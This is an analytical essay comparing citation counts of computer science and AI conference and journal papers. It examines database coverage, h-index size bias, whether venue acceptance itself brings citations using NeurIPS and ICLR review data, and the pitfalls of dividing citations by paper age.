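Among the AI venues, the journals IEEE TPAMI (34) and *Machine Learning* (32.5) had much higher median citation counts than AAAI (20), the highest-ranked conference by this measure. ICML had a median of 14 and NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had 12. The conferences with the higher medians were level with mid-range journals and ahead of the lowest-ranked ones.

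### How much the database explains

Google Scholar and Web of Science can give very different citation counts for the same conference. SIGMOD research papers from 1994 to 2003 averaged 70 citations in Google Scholar in 2005. Franceschet (2009), in *The skewness of computer science*, found 76 SIGMOD papers from 1999 in Web of Science, with an average of 3 citations each by August 2009. The two samples differ, and the Web of Science sample may also include demonstrations and other short items, which made up 41% of SIGMOD's publications from 1994 to 2003. But even if research papers had received all the Web of Science citations, they would have averaged only about 5 each, despite having had more time to be cited.

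Some of the extra citations in Google Scholar come from theses and technical reports, which Web of Science deliberately excludes. Others are citations it should have recorded but missed because it was poor at linking references to conference papers in those years.

Journals lost citations too. The impact factors that Rahm calculated from Google Scholar for the two database journals were much higher than the official ones from Web of Science. (A venue's impact factor is the average number of citations received in a given year by its papers from the previous two years.) But gaps in a database usually remove a larger share of the citations to conference papers, because more of those citations come from other conference papers. In Franceschet's data, conference papers supplied 67% of the citations to other conference papers but only 44% of the citations to journal papers. A database without any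 citing conference papers would therefore keep 33% of the citations to conference papers and 56% of those to journal papers. The ratio of journal to conference citations would rise by a factor of 1.7 (0.56 ÷ 0.33) without any change in citing habits.

That factor is too small to explain Franceschet's result, since journal papers had 7.6 times as many citations as conference papers. Faulty linking probably explains some of the rest. The search also included papers from any conference in the index, however minor. Among papers mentioning neural networks, the closest of the ten topics to machine learning, 4,131 conference papers averaged 0.67 citations and 1,673 journal papers averaged 6.78, a tenfold gap. Given the problems with Web of Science's SIGMOD data, these averages are weak evidence of how often researchers cited conference papers on neural networks.

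The ACM records are also incomplete. Chen and Konstan expected to undercount citations in AI because AAAI published many papers outside the collection. They checked the counts for 50 cited conference papers against Google Scholar and found that the two were closely correlated. They did not check any journal papers, so the test supports comparisons between conferences but does not show whether the ACM counts are as complete for journal papers as for conference papers.

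Their result also depends on the citation window. Conference papers led after two years, but among papers published before 2003, journal papers led after four years, with 4.03 citations to 3.16. A short window may favour conference papers because they get most of their citations from other conference papers, which appear quickly.

However, the choice of citation database cannot explain the whole conflict. The studies of database research and of AI both used Google Scholar, yet the leading conferences were cited more than the leading journals in one study and less in the other.

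### How much the choice of venues explains

The database study compared two elite conferences with two journals. Freyne and colleagues included much weaker conferences, such as ICANN, a neural-network conference with a median of 3, but their best conferences still trailed the best journals. Research habits may simply have differed between databases and AI. The way they chose journals matters as well. Freyne and colleagues sorted the journals into tiers by impact factor, so the journals in the top tier were there because they were highly cited. (Vrettas and Sanderson describe these tiers as grades from Australia's research assessment, which is a mistake.)

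The comparison also depends on whether it uses the mean or the median. A single 1994 paper on finding patterns in shopping data, with 2,261 citations, raised VLDB's mean from 46 to 50. Conference citations seem to be especially skewed. In Franceschet's data on computer science papers from 1999, the most cited conference paper had 2,707 citations and the most cited journal paper had 1,014, but 56% of conference papers had none, compared with 21% of journal papers. The mean was 4.31 for conferences and 11.69 for journals, and the median was 0 for conferences and 4 for journals. Journals are ahead on both measures in Web of Science, but the few very highly cited conference papers raise the conference mean and not the median.

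Chen and Konstan show that the answer depends heavily on which conferences a study includes. Conferences that accepted less than 20% of submissions averaged as many as 3.5 citations per paper after two years, while those that accepted more than 55% averaged less than half a citation. Papers in ACM journals were cited about as often as papers at conferences with a 30% acceptance rate. A researcher could therefore make either conferences or journals appear more cited by changing the acceptance-rate cut-off. In *Impact Factors for Computer Science Conferences*, Eickhoff calculated impact factors for 88 top-ranking conferences and found that some matched those of high-ranking journals, but this finding cannot be generalized to the thousands of other conferences.

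A conference's rejection rate is only a rough guide to how often its papers are cited. Freyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between rejection rates and median citations across 23 AI conferences. AAAI and its European counterpart, ECAI, had similar rejection rates, but AAAI's median was 20 citations and ECAI's was 7.

Rahm's 2008 article has the best evidence from this period on the mix of venues. It gives totals for all venues and for the 100 most cited venues of each type, using data from Libra, an early Microsoft search service for computer science papers. The remaining rows below come from subtraction.

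| Venues | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most cited journals | 190,000 | 7.5 |
| Other 371 journals | 131,000 | 1.7 |
| All 471 journals | 321,000 | 5.2 |
| 100 most cited conferences and workshops | 167,000 | 7.3 |
| Other 2,197 conferences and workshops | 418,000 | 1.3 |
| All 2,297 conferences and workshops | 585,000 | 3.0 |

Journal papers averaged 2.2 more citations than conference papers. The gap was only about 0.3 between the top 100 journals and the top 100 conferences, and 0.4 among the other venues. Most of the overall gap is a composition effect, meaning that it arises because a larger share of journal papers appeared in top venues. The top 100 journals published 59% of all journal papers, while the top 100 conferences published only 29% of conference papers. If 59% of conference papers had also appeared in top venues, conference papers would have averaged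 4.8 citations, not far below the journal average of 5.2.

A weakness of this calculation is that it groups venues by the same measure it compares. The top 100 is also a much more selective group for conferences (4% of all venues) than for journals (21%). Grouping venues by expert opinion would be better.

### Results by quality grade

Vrettas and Sanderson compared conference and journal citations in 2015 with a much larger sample, again covering computer science as a whole. They combined quality grades from Australian academics with citations from Microsoft Academic Search, Libra's successor. The sample contained 195,513 papers from 630 conferences and 108,600 papers from 290 journals, published from 2007 to 2011. The main comparison uses long papers (at least five pages).

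| Grade | Mean citations, conferences | Mean citations, journals | Share of conference papers | Share of journal papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 9.5 | 7.0 | 11% | 19% |
| A | 4.8 | 4.8 | 22% | 28% |
| B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 32% | 32% |
| C | 1.8 | 2.6 | 34% | 21% |

Among papers of all lengths, those at A* conferences had 36% more citations than those in A* journals. In grade A there was no difference, and in grades B and C journal papers had more citations. The differences in grades A*, B and C were statistically significant, though only modestly for A*.

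Vrettas and Sanderson's overall averages, 4.7 for conferences and 4.5 for journals, hide the pattern because the conferences' lead in A* cancels out their deficit in B and C. Each overall figure is the plain mean of the four grade averages rather than a mean over all papers, so the 22,099 papers from A* conferences count for as much as the 66,906 from C conferences.

Weighting each grade by its number of papers gives an average of about 3.6 for conferences and 4.3 for journals. Elsewhere in the same article, Vrettas and Sanderson put the averages for long papers at 2.6 and 4.2. It is unclear why the conference figure is so much lower than the grade averages imply, but journals lead either way. Computer science papers in journals can therefore be expected to have more citations on average than those in conferences, except at the elite venues, where conference papers have more.

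The A* result may partly reflect how the experts awarded the grades. The A* grades for conferences came from a separate list that an Australian computer science association drew up in 2008. Only 7% of the conferences in the sample received an A*, compared with 10% of the journals, so the standard for conferences may have been higher. The experts also probably had some idea of which venues were highly cited. Average citation rates varied more among A* conferences than among A* journals, with standard deviations of 6.0 and 2.8, and a few very successful conferences pulled the conference average up.

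Matching the venues was also difficult. In a test on 250 conference names, the best version of the matching program found the right conference for 67% of them, the wrong one for 3% and nothing for 30%. Fewer than half of the conferences and journals on the Australian list were in the final sample. Vrettas and Sanderson checked by hand for further errors and found none that would affect the comparison.

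Paper length also affected the results. Papers of up to four pages made up 17% of the conference sample and 5% of the journal sample, and averaged only 1.0 citation at conferences and 1.4 in journals. A study that counts every item in the proceedings will therefore make conferences look worse than one that counts only full papers. Among longer papers, citations continued to rise with length, although individual papers varied enormously.

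Among papers from 2007, the oldest in the sample, those in A* conferences averaged 16.9 citations and those in A* journals 14.0. Among papers from 2011, the newest, the journal papers averaged 0.6 and the conference papers 0.3. These results do not fit a pattern in which conference papers lead early and journal papers catch up, so the pattern that Chen and Konstan found in ACM's publications may not hold more widely.

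### Recent figures for AI conferences

All of these studies predate the enormous growth of machine-learning conferences. The most recent papers in the Vrettas and Sanderson sample appeared in 2011, before ICLR existed. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) provide much newer figures in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, which covers 60,406 long papers from the main tracks of seven AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The citation counts run to October 2025 and come almost entirely from Semantic Scholar. Besides venues already described, the conferences include IJCAI, a general AI conference, and EMNLP and NAACL, which publish research on language.

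| Conference | Papers | Mean citations | Papers with at least 1,000 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 7,691 | 230 | 2.94% |
| NAACL | 2,540 | 163 | 0.75% |
| NeurIPS | 18,701 | 127 | 1.51% |
| ACL | 4,965 | 98 | 1.09% |
| EMNLP | 7,106 | 81 | 0.73% |
| AAAI | 12,786 | 56 | 0.48% |
| IJCAI | 6,617 | 37 | 0.17% |

The typical paper was cited far less than the means suggest. ICLR's median was 35, less than a sixth of its mean. NAACL's mean was well above ACL's, but its median was lower, at 26 compared with 32. A few famous papers can raise the mean of a small conference this way.

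These raw means also mix papers of very different ages. A paper from 2014 had about eleven years to collect citations, while one from late 2024 had less than a year. Fast-growing conferences have a larger share of recent papers, which lowers their means. ICLR grew by an average of 55% a year and IJCAI by only 5%, so age should have favoured IJCAI. ICLR's mean was still six times as high, so age differences are unlikely to explain that gap. When Ma and colleagues followed the conferences year by year, ICLR still came first overall and IJCAI last. The raw means are a less reliable guide for conferences whose means are closer together, such as ACL and EMNLP.

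Ma and colleagues also conclude that citations have not kept up with the conferences' growth. They base this on a measure that divides the growth factor for citations by the growth factor for papers. Both factors are positive, so the result cannot be negative, but they report a value of −4.98 for IJCAI in 2016. They must therefore have calculated at least some values differently from their stated formula. The means and medians do not depend on this measure.

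The study covers no journals, so it cannot show whether conference papers are now cited more than papers in JMLR, TMLR or IEEE TPAMI. The medians of 34 for IEEE TPAMI and 12 for NeurIPS don't show this either, because they are for papers from 2000 to 2003. That sample also left out JMLR, and TMLR did not yet exist. A large mean for ICLR is weak evidence by itself that conference papers are cited more, since a journal that published equally popular work in the same years might also have a large mean.

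A fair comparison would take papers from the same years, count their citations in the same database, and report medians as well as means. It would also need a rule for assigning citations when the same research appeared as both a conference paper and a journal paper, as Faster R-CNN did. Chen and Konstan faced this problem with the ACM's journals and had no data to solve it.

### Why larger venues have a higher h-index

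Google Scholar ranks venues by h5, the h-index of the papers a venue published in the last five complete years. An h5 of 100 means 100 of those papers have at least 100 citations each. The metric works for both conferences and journals, and a single highly cited paper barely affects it. But h5 rises when a venue publishes more papers, even if they are no better.

Vrettas and Sanderson compared conferences and journals by mean citations because the mean depends less than h5 on how many papers a venue publishes. The rank correlation between size and h5 was 0.70 for computer science journals and 0.39 for conferences, while the correlation between size and mean citations was 0.16 for journals and −0.03 for conferences. Size and h5 were even more closely related in arXiv, whose sections Google Scholar ranks as if each were a journal. Across sixteen sections, the rank correlation was 0.93. One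 section on particle physics ranked 25th in the world with an h5 of 141, but it had received 21,817 papers in five years.

A little algebra shows how fast h should grow. Highly cited papers often follow a power law, which means that the share of papers with at least x citations falls in proportion to a power of x:

share with at least x citations = c × x^(−a)

The constant c is larger for venues with better-cited papers, and a sets how quickly high citation counts become rare. A venue with N papers has N × c × x^(−a) papers with at least x citations. The h-index is the point at which the number of papers equals the number of citations, so

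N × c × h^(−a) = h

Multiplying both sides by h^a gives h^(1 + a) = c × N, and therefore

h = (c × N)^(1/(1 + a))

So h grows as N to the power 1/(1 + a), and this power is always less than 1. If a is 1.5, the power is 0.4, and doubling a venue's size without changing its quality raises its h-index by 32%.

Dividing h by the number of papers, N, overcorrects for a venue's size. Because h grows more slowly than N, h/N falls as a venue grows, in proportion to N to the power −a/(1 + a). Each increase in h requires both another paper and more citations per paper. To raise its h-index from 100 to 101, a venue needs 101 papers with at least 101 citations each. A workshop that publishes one paper, cited once, has an h/N of 100%, the highest possible score.

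Three invented venues show the size of the effect. In each, a is 1.5 and exactly 10% of papers have at least 100 citations, so papers in all three are equally well cited.

| Papers (N) | h | h/N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 251 | 2.5% |

The largest venue has six times the h of the smallest, but one-sixteenth of its h/N. Dividing by N therefore replaces a bias towards large venues with a stronger bias towards small ones.

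Several sources support the h-index, h, growing as about the 0.4 power of the number of papers, N. Egghe and Rousseau (2006), in *An informetric model for the Hirsch-index*, derived the general relationship, in which the power is 1/α and α = 1 + a. Molinari and Molinari (2008), in *A new methodology for ranking scientific institutions*, found a power of about 0.4 at every institution and journal they examined, for large sets of up to 100,000 papers. *Scaling the h-index for different scientific ISI fields* uses a steeper power law, with a = 2, which makes h grow as the cube root of N.

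The formula also works well on Franceschet's computer science papers from 1999. The most cited 4% of the journal papers followed a power law with a = 1.80, and the most cited 3% of the conference papers followed one with a = 1.38. From these two tails, the formula predicts an h-index of 108 for the journal papers and 68 for the conference papers, compared with actual values of 106 and 65. The power law held only for these highly cited papers, but they determine h in a set of this size.

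Ma and colleagues tried to correct for size with h/N, which they call the normalised h-index. The last column below uses h/N^0.4 instead. AAAI's h-index is calculated from its h/N.

| Conference | h | h/N | h/N^0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL | 187 | 7.36% | 8.1 |
| ICLR | 494 | 6.42% | 13.8 |
| ACL | 299 | 6.02% | 9.9 |
| EMNLP | 284 | 4.00% | 8.2 |
| NeurIPS | 564 | 3.02% | 11.0 |
| IJCAI | 196 | 2.96% | 5.8 |
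| AAAI | about 315 | 2.46% | 7.2 |

NAACL, the smallest conference, ranks first by h/N, and the two largest, NeurIPS and AAAI, rank fifth and last. With the milder correction, ICLR leads, NeurIPS moves up to second and IJCAI drops to last. Ranking by the share of papers with at least 1,000 citations, which does not depend on size in the same way, gives almost the same order. Only NAACL and EMNLP swap places, and they are nearly level on both measures. Using a cube root or a power of 0.42 instead hardly changes the ranking.

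A simulation supports the same conclusion. *The inconsistency of h-index* (2020) generated 30 sets of citation counts resembling those of real countries and institutions, and compared h with the number of papers above fixed thresholds, such as 50 or 100 citations. The h-index generally rose with that number, but there were many exceptions. h divided by N had no correlation with the share of papers above the threshold. If the papers being compared are of similar age, reporting that share directly is simpler than correcting h and doesn't require assuming a power law.

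## Whether the venue itself brings citations

A venue's papers may be highly cited for three reasons. The venue may select papers that would be cited often wherever they appeared. It may make papers more visible, so more researchers find them. Or its prestige may make researchers more willing to cite papers they already know. ICLR's high citation average among AI conferences could come from any or all of these.

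The explanations differ in what they predict for the same paper at another venue.

| Explanation | The same paper at a less-cited venue | The same, if every likely reader has already seen a preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | As many citations | As many citations |
| Visibility | Fewer, because fewer people find it | As many citations |
| Prestige | Fewer, because the venue impresses readers less | Still fewer |

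A more competitive conference could get better-cited papers even if its reviewers chose at random, because researchers choose where to submit. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) points out that researchers who expect few citations for a paper may send it to a less competitive conference.

In an invented example, journal papers average 20 citations and conference papers 12, but the journal papers would have averaged 17 if the conference had published them. Selection then accounts for 5 citations of the 8-citation gap, and the venue's own effect accounts for the other 3.

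gap in averages = venue effect + selection

20 − 12 = (20 − 17) + (17 − 12)

The journal's papers receive 20 citations and the other venue's receive 12. Of the 8-citation difference, 3 come from the journal itself and 5 from its papers being ones that would attract more citations anyway. Anyone can look up the 20 and the 12, but it is hard to know that the journal's papers would have received 17 at the other venue, because a paper normally appears at only one of the two.

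### Identical papers in two journals

Two journals occasionally publish the same paper. In *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, Larivière and Gingras (2009) searched Web of Science for pairs of papers with the same title, first author and number of references. They found 4,532 pairs in journals with different impact factors.

| Measure | Copy in the higher-impact journal | Copy in the lower-impact journal |
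|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 11.9 | 6.33 |
| Median citations | 2.74 | 1.60 |
| Share without citations | 30.5% | 41.1% |

Selection cannot explain the gap if the two copies are the same paper, and a few false matches would not change the result much. The copy in the higher-impact journal had more citations in 1,977 pairs and fewer in 1,006, or about a third of the pairs where the counts differed. The counts were equal in the other 1,549 pairs, mostly because neither copy had any citations.

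The gap also varied by discipline. The means were 5.02 and 1.78 for pairs in engineering and technology, and 10.02 and 3.57 for pairs in physics. The 74 pairs in mathematics showed no gap (5.00 and 5.05). Larivière and Gingras give no separate figures for computer science, and they compared only journals.

The ratio of nearly two to one probably overstates what an author gains by choosing the better journal. Suppose ten researchers come across both copies and all cite the one in the better-known journal. The gap is then ten citations, but the paper would have received all ten if it had appeared only in the other journal. Duplicates are also weak evidence about a field's leading venues because they are unusual papers. In *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (2009), the same two researchers found that duplicates make up about one paper in 2,000, generally appear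 in journals with below-average impact factors and receive fewer citations than other papers.

### Citations before and after publication

Preprints offer a way to study ordinary papers. A journal cannot have caused the citations a preprint received before the journal published it, so those citations indicate how much attention the paper attracted on its own. Traag (2019), in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, applied this idea to arXiv preprints, 727,186 of which had an identifiable published version.

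In Traag's model, each paper attracts citations at its own rate, φ, while it is only a preprint. After publication, the rate becomes φ × θ, where θ is the journal's multiplier. If θ is 1, the journal has no effect on the rate. The model also accounts for interest in a paper fading with age and for cited papers tending to attract further citations.

Traag found both selection and a journal effect. Across fields and years, a journal's impact had an average correlation of 0.54 with the typical φ of its papers and 0.45 with its multiplier. For condensed matter papers that *Nature* published in 2016, the multiplier was between 6.0 and 9.9. According to the model, such a paper with about 200 citations would have had fewer than 10 if it had stayed on arXiv.

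The multipliers compare publishing in a journal with not publishing in one, so the gain over an ordinary journal would be smaller. They may also be too high, because Traag counted only citations from published articles. Traag notes that including citations from preprints would probably raise the count before publication and shrink the journal effect. The papers come mostly from physics and mathematics. Machine-learning authors often cite a preprint within months, and in preprints of their own, so leaving out those citations could distort the result badly in that field.

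Traag's method cannot separate visibility from prestige, because either would raise θ. A prominent journal has more readers, and researchers may also prefer to cite it.

### The NeurIPS reviewing experiments

NeurIPS came close to running an ideal experiment on the value of acceptance when it had two committees review the same submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. If NeurIPS had followed the decisions of one committee, chosen at random, chance would have decided which of the 43 were accepted. But it accepted every paper that either committee wanted, so there were no rejected papers among the 43 to compare with the accepted ones. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 conference did almost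 the same, except that it rejected a few papers with serious flaws.

The organisers of the experiments also chose at random which papers to review twice, which gave those papers a second chance of acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that this led to 92 extra acceptances in 2021, about 10% of the 882 papers they analysed. If acceptance brings citations, the papers reviewed twice should have slightly more citations on average than the papers reviewed once, counting accepted and rejected papers in both groups. Dividing the difference in average citations by 0.10 would give the effect of acceptance on papers near the acceptance threshold.

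The estimate would be very imprecise. If acceptance added 20 citations to a paper, the mean citation count of the 882 papers would rise by only about 2, and one paper with 1,800 citations would raise it by as much. The researcher would also need the list of rejected papers, which NeurIPS keeps private by default.

Cortes and Lawrence tested whether reviewers' scores predicted citations seven years later. They used the logarithm of the citation count, which limits the influence of the most cited papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores had no detectable connection with citations. They found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers in Semantic Scholar, and among those the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out influential ones.

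If that is right, selection raised NeurIPS's average mainly by keeping out weak papers. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and the accepted papers had a limited range of scores, which by itself pushes a correlation towards zero. Other venues also published 427 of the 680 rejected papers, including 72 at AAAI and 33 at ICML, and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

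### Accepted and rejected papers at ICLR

ICLR makes the scores of rejected submissions public, so anyone can compare them with later citations. Two early studies drew opposite conclusions about whether acceptance itself brings citations. For ICLR 2020, *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found a correlation of 0.46 between scores and citation rates across all submissions, but only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers. It attributed most of the overall correlation to the exposure that accepted papers get. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that rejected papers with higher scores still tended to have more citations in 2017–2019, and concluded that rejection made no difference.

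Neither conclusion follows from the figures. Separating accepted from rejected papers narrows the range of scores in each group, which lowers the correlations even if the conference has no effect on citations. And rejected papers with high scores could still be cited more than rejected papers with low scores even if rejection had halved every paper's citations.

Stronger evidence of selection comes from 10,625 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) selected the rejected papers with the highest mean review scores each year, taking a number equal to 10% of that year's acceptances. On average, these papers ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than papers selected because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic, a rule that did about as well as a lottery. Appearing at ICLR that year cannot explain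 the difference, because ICLR rejected all of these papers. Other venues may explain some of it, if the papers with the best scores went on to better ones.

Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that only 28.8% of 24,900 rejected submissions ever reappeared. Much of the difference seems to come from the denominator, because the 24,900 are all submissions that ICLR did not accept, including the withdrawn papers that Wang left out. The number of papers found is similar, at 7,167 compared with about 7,400 for Wang. The papers that nobody can find probably have few citations, so a study that leaves them out will underestimate the citations lost to rejection.

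A better design would compare papers just above an acceptance threshold with papers just below it. If the two groups are almost equally good, a later gap in citations is probably due to acceptance. ICLR, however, has no sharp threshold. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, identified 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 with borderline scores, of which ICLR accepted 4,922. The chance of acceptance rose gradually from about 12% at the bottom of this band to 86% at the top. Area chairs made the decisions, and an area chair who has read two papers with the same score may well accept the better one, so a gap in citations could still reflect the quality of the papers. Ibrahim and colleagues used the band to test whether some groups of authors were held to a higher standard, not to estimate how many citations acceptance brings.

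Tied scores could provide a cleaner test. In a simulation of ICLR 2027, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) found that 17% of papers had a mean rating above the acceptance line and 21% had a rating exactly on it. With an acceptance rate of 32%, the conference would accept about 70% of the tied papers. If it chose among them by lottery, comparing the later citations of the accepted and rejected papers would show how much acceptance adds to a borderline paper's citations. The comparison would still be with whatever venue accepted the rejected papers next, and the difference would include any effect of the delay.

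### The same authors at different conferences

Researchers who work on language can publish at a specialist conference such as ACL or at a general machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) used software to match each paper from a general conference to the three papers from language venues in the same year with the most similar titles and abstracts. The papers at general conferences had about 75% more citations than their matches. When Jurgens compared papers by the same author, the gap grew to 118%.

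Matching papers can remove some misleading differences. *Twin Papers* (2022) looked at papers from four conferences, where having "learning" in the title seemed to bring more citations. This was because the word is common at the two machine-learning conferences, which have more citations than the two theory conferences. The apparent benefit disappeared when the study compared paired papers.

Jurgens's comparison of papers by the same author makes it unlikely that the whole gap comes from better-known researchers favouring general conferences. But researchers could still be sending their best work there, and they do seem to know which of their papers is best. At ICML 2023, authors ranked their own submissions, and *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that the papers they ranked highly received significantly more citations, among both accepted and rejected papers. The language venues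 also appear to include workshops and Findings, a less selective tier for papers that miss the main conference.

Jurgens calls the gap a venue effect in the results, but says in the limitations that the study makes no causal claim. The limitations section describes the study correctly. The 75% gap is too large to ignore, but it is unclear how much of it would remain if authors chose their conferences at random.

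### Talks, spotlights and posters

Most accepted papers get a poster. A few also get a full talk, called an oral, and some get a spotlight, which is usually a shorter talk. All appear in the same proceedings, under the same venue name. Talks make papers more visible, but organisers give them to papers they consider especially good or interesting, so visibility and selection still change together. The oral or spotlight label may also add some prestige.

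*ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), a web page without a named author, gives the mean and median citations for each type.

| Conference | Oral, mean (median) | Spotlight, mean (median) | Poster, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 452.9 (23.5) | 84.0 (15) | 121.6 (12) |
| NeurIPS | 390.4 (54) | 192.9 (13) | 109.8 (14) |
| ICML | 213.1 (48) | 66.8 (24) | 90.1 (6) |

These figures are rough. They pool papers of very different ages, and the page records missing counts as −1, which gives ICML's rejected papers an average of −0.3 citations. Orals lead on both measures at all three conferences. Spotlights do not consistently beat posters, which suggests that the label alone does not bring many citations, though differences in age could hide an effect. "Attention Is All You Need" has more than a third of all citations to NeurIPS spotlights, and without it their mean falls from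 193 to 124.

At CVPR in 2008, the median oral paper had more than twice as many citations as the median poster paper, according to *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019). Citations at CVPR then grew so much that later posters had as many as earlier orals, so presentation types can only be compared within the same year.

*The Publication Choice Problem* (2025) uses CVPR's citation gap to set the strength of a signalling effect in a mathematical model. It uses CVPR rather than NeurIPS because NeurIPS often gives spotlights to theoretical papers, which tend to have fewer citations. That is a form of selection, and switching to CVPR does not remove any selection that happens there. The model assumes that talks bring citations, so fitting it to the gap cannot confirm that they do.

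The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that the choice of talks is close to arbitrary. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral or spotlight and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about one. Each committee also rejected 13 of the papers that the other had picked. Selection therefore seems unlikely to explain all of a large citation gap between orals and posters. It may explain some of it, because organisers consider how widely a paper will interest people, and that probably helps to predict citations. A conference could find out how much by drawing lots for talks from a shortlist.

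There is some evidence from outside machine learning that meeting other researchers affects whom a researcher cites. *Comments are welcome* (2020) describes a study by Iaria and colleagues of the years during and after the First World War, when scientists from the Central powers could not attend international conferences. Citations between them and Allied scientists fell, although the war disrupted much else besides conferences.

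### How early preprints weaken the link

A venue can make a paper more visible only to people who would not have found it otherwise. When researchers first saw papers in the proceedings, nearly all of a paper's readers were in that group. Now many may read the preprint before any venue accepts the paper. Across all fields, preprints appear about 14 months before the reviewed version, according to *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021). The wait can be shorter in machine learning if the first conference accepts the paper, but each rejection lengthens it.

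Some papers are highly cited without appearing at the conference they were submitted to. YOLOv6, which describes an object-detection system, was withdrawn from ICLR 2024 by its authors but has 3,106 citations, the most of any submission to that conference in the *Conference Analysis*.

*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) covers 4,392 papers from 16 computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016, all of them on arXiv. Those posted there before acceptance had 65% more citations in the calendar year after the conference than those posted later, adjusting for the conference, the most prominent author's h-index and how long the paper had been online.

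Early visibility may not explain the gap. Authors may post their best work sooner, and Feldman and colleagues say that their result is not causal. Time online also had no clear separate effect. An extra year was associated with about 19% more citations, but this could easily be due to chance. If early papers gained mainly from longer exposure, time online should have a stronger effect, although early posting and time online overlap and are hard to separate.

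Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, asked instead whether early posting helps a paper get into ICLR. They matched 1,486 early preprints from 2018 to 2022 with similar submissions that were not posted early, and used later citations to adjust for quality. The effect on acceptance was below 4 percentage points in seven of nine versions of the analysis, and was not statistically significant in four.

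This adjustment works only if early posting does not itself bring citations. Elazar and colleagues assume it does not, so their study is not evidence that preprints bring no citations. They count citations from the day a paper first appeared so that early papers do not get extra time. If the assumption is wrong, the adjustment will attribute some of the citations that early posting brought to higher paper quality, and the study will underestimate the effect of early posting on acceptance.

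Preprints can also influence selection, because they reveal who wrote a paper that reviewers are supposed to judge anonymously. Ibrahim and colleagues compared borderline papers with the same scores. When a preprint had made the authors identifiable, papers without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 3.4 percentage points lower than the others. Without such a preprint, the gap was 0.2 points. This was not clear evidence of unfairness, since the rejected papers from less prestigious institutions did not do better afterwards.

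If most of a paper's potential readers have already seen the preprint, any remaining effect of the venue is more likely to come from prestige. But venues still help people choose what to read. Tens of thousands of new papers appear each year, so a researcher may skip a preprint in June and read it in December because NeurIPS accepted it.

### Whether authors should choose journals

Franceschet's advice to publish in journals, like similar advice from others, can appeal to their higher average citation counts. For an author who wants citations, the argument needs four premises:

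1. Journal papers have more citations on average than conference papers.
2. The averages describe the venues the author is choosing between.
3. The same paper would receive more citations in the journal than at the conference.
4. The extra citations are worth the extra time and work.

The evidence supports the claim about averages for computer science as a whole, but elite conferences are an exception, and there are no good recent figures for machine learning. The averages include thousands of minor conferences that an author choosing between NeurIPS and JMLR would never consider, so they are a poor guide to that choice. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the author's career and how quickly the result will become outdated.

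The evidence does not support the claim that the same paper would gain citations by moving to a journal. Larivière and Gingras compared journals with other journals, Traag compared journals with arXiv alone, and Jurgens mainly compared conferences with other conferences. The first two studies give authors some reason to prefer a prominent venue, but no reason to prefer a journal to an equally prominent conference. In the invented example, an author who trusted the averages would expect to gain 8 citations by choosing the journal but would gain only 3. If the journal papers would also have averaged 20 citations at the conference, the gain would be zero, yet the averages would not change.

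## Citations per year and why dividing by age is not enough

Raw citation counts favour older papers, and the simplest correction is to divide a paper's citation count, c, by its age in years, a:

citations per year = c ÷ a

A paper with 60 citations after six years and one with 20 after two years both score 10 citations per year. This comparison is fair only if citations arrive at a constant rate from the day of publication. A paper that gains r citations every year has r × a citations at age a, so dividing by a gives r at any age. If the rate changes, the score depends on when somebody checks it.

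| Age in years | New citations that year | Total | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 26 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 30 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 36 | 4.5 |

The score more than triples between the first and third years, then falls by about a third by the eighth. It rises when the latest year brings more citations than the average so far, and falls when that year brings fewer. Dividing by age therefore disadvantages very young papers and can also disadvantage old ones.

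A citation delay is enough to cause the first problem. If a paper gains no citations for d years and then r a year, its score at age a is r × (1 − d/a). With a delay of one year, the score is half the true rate at age two and 90% at age ten.

Microsoft left citation counts unadjusted in a 2018 analysis of ICML papers because finding the correct adjustment was "a nontrivial problem".

### How citations build up

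Most evidence on the timing of citations comes from reference lists. The age of a reference is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited one. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, calculated the ages of references in papers from ten AI conferences. In papers from 2018 to 2022, references to work published two years earlier were the most common, and the number of references dropped sharply for older work. The mean age was about five years, because some references were much older.

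*Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) found a similar pattern in language research. After the peak, the share of references halved about every four years. The curve for journal papers ran roughly a year behind the curve for conference papers. References in journal papers had a mean age of 7.16 years, compared with 5.91 years in conference papers. Slower publication in journals could explain much of that difference.

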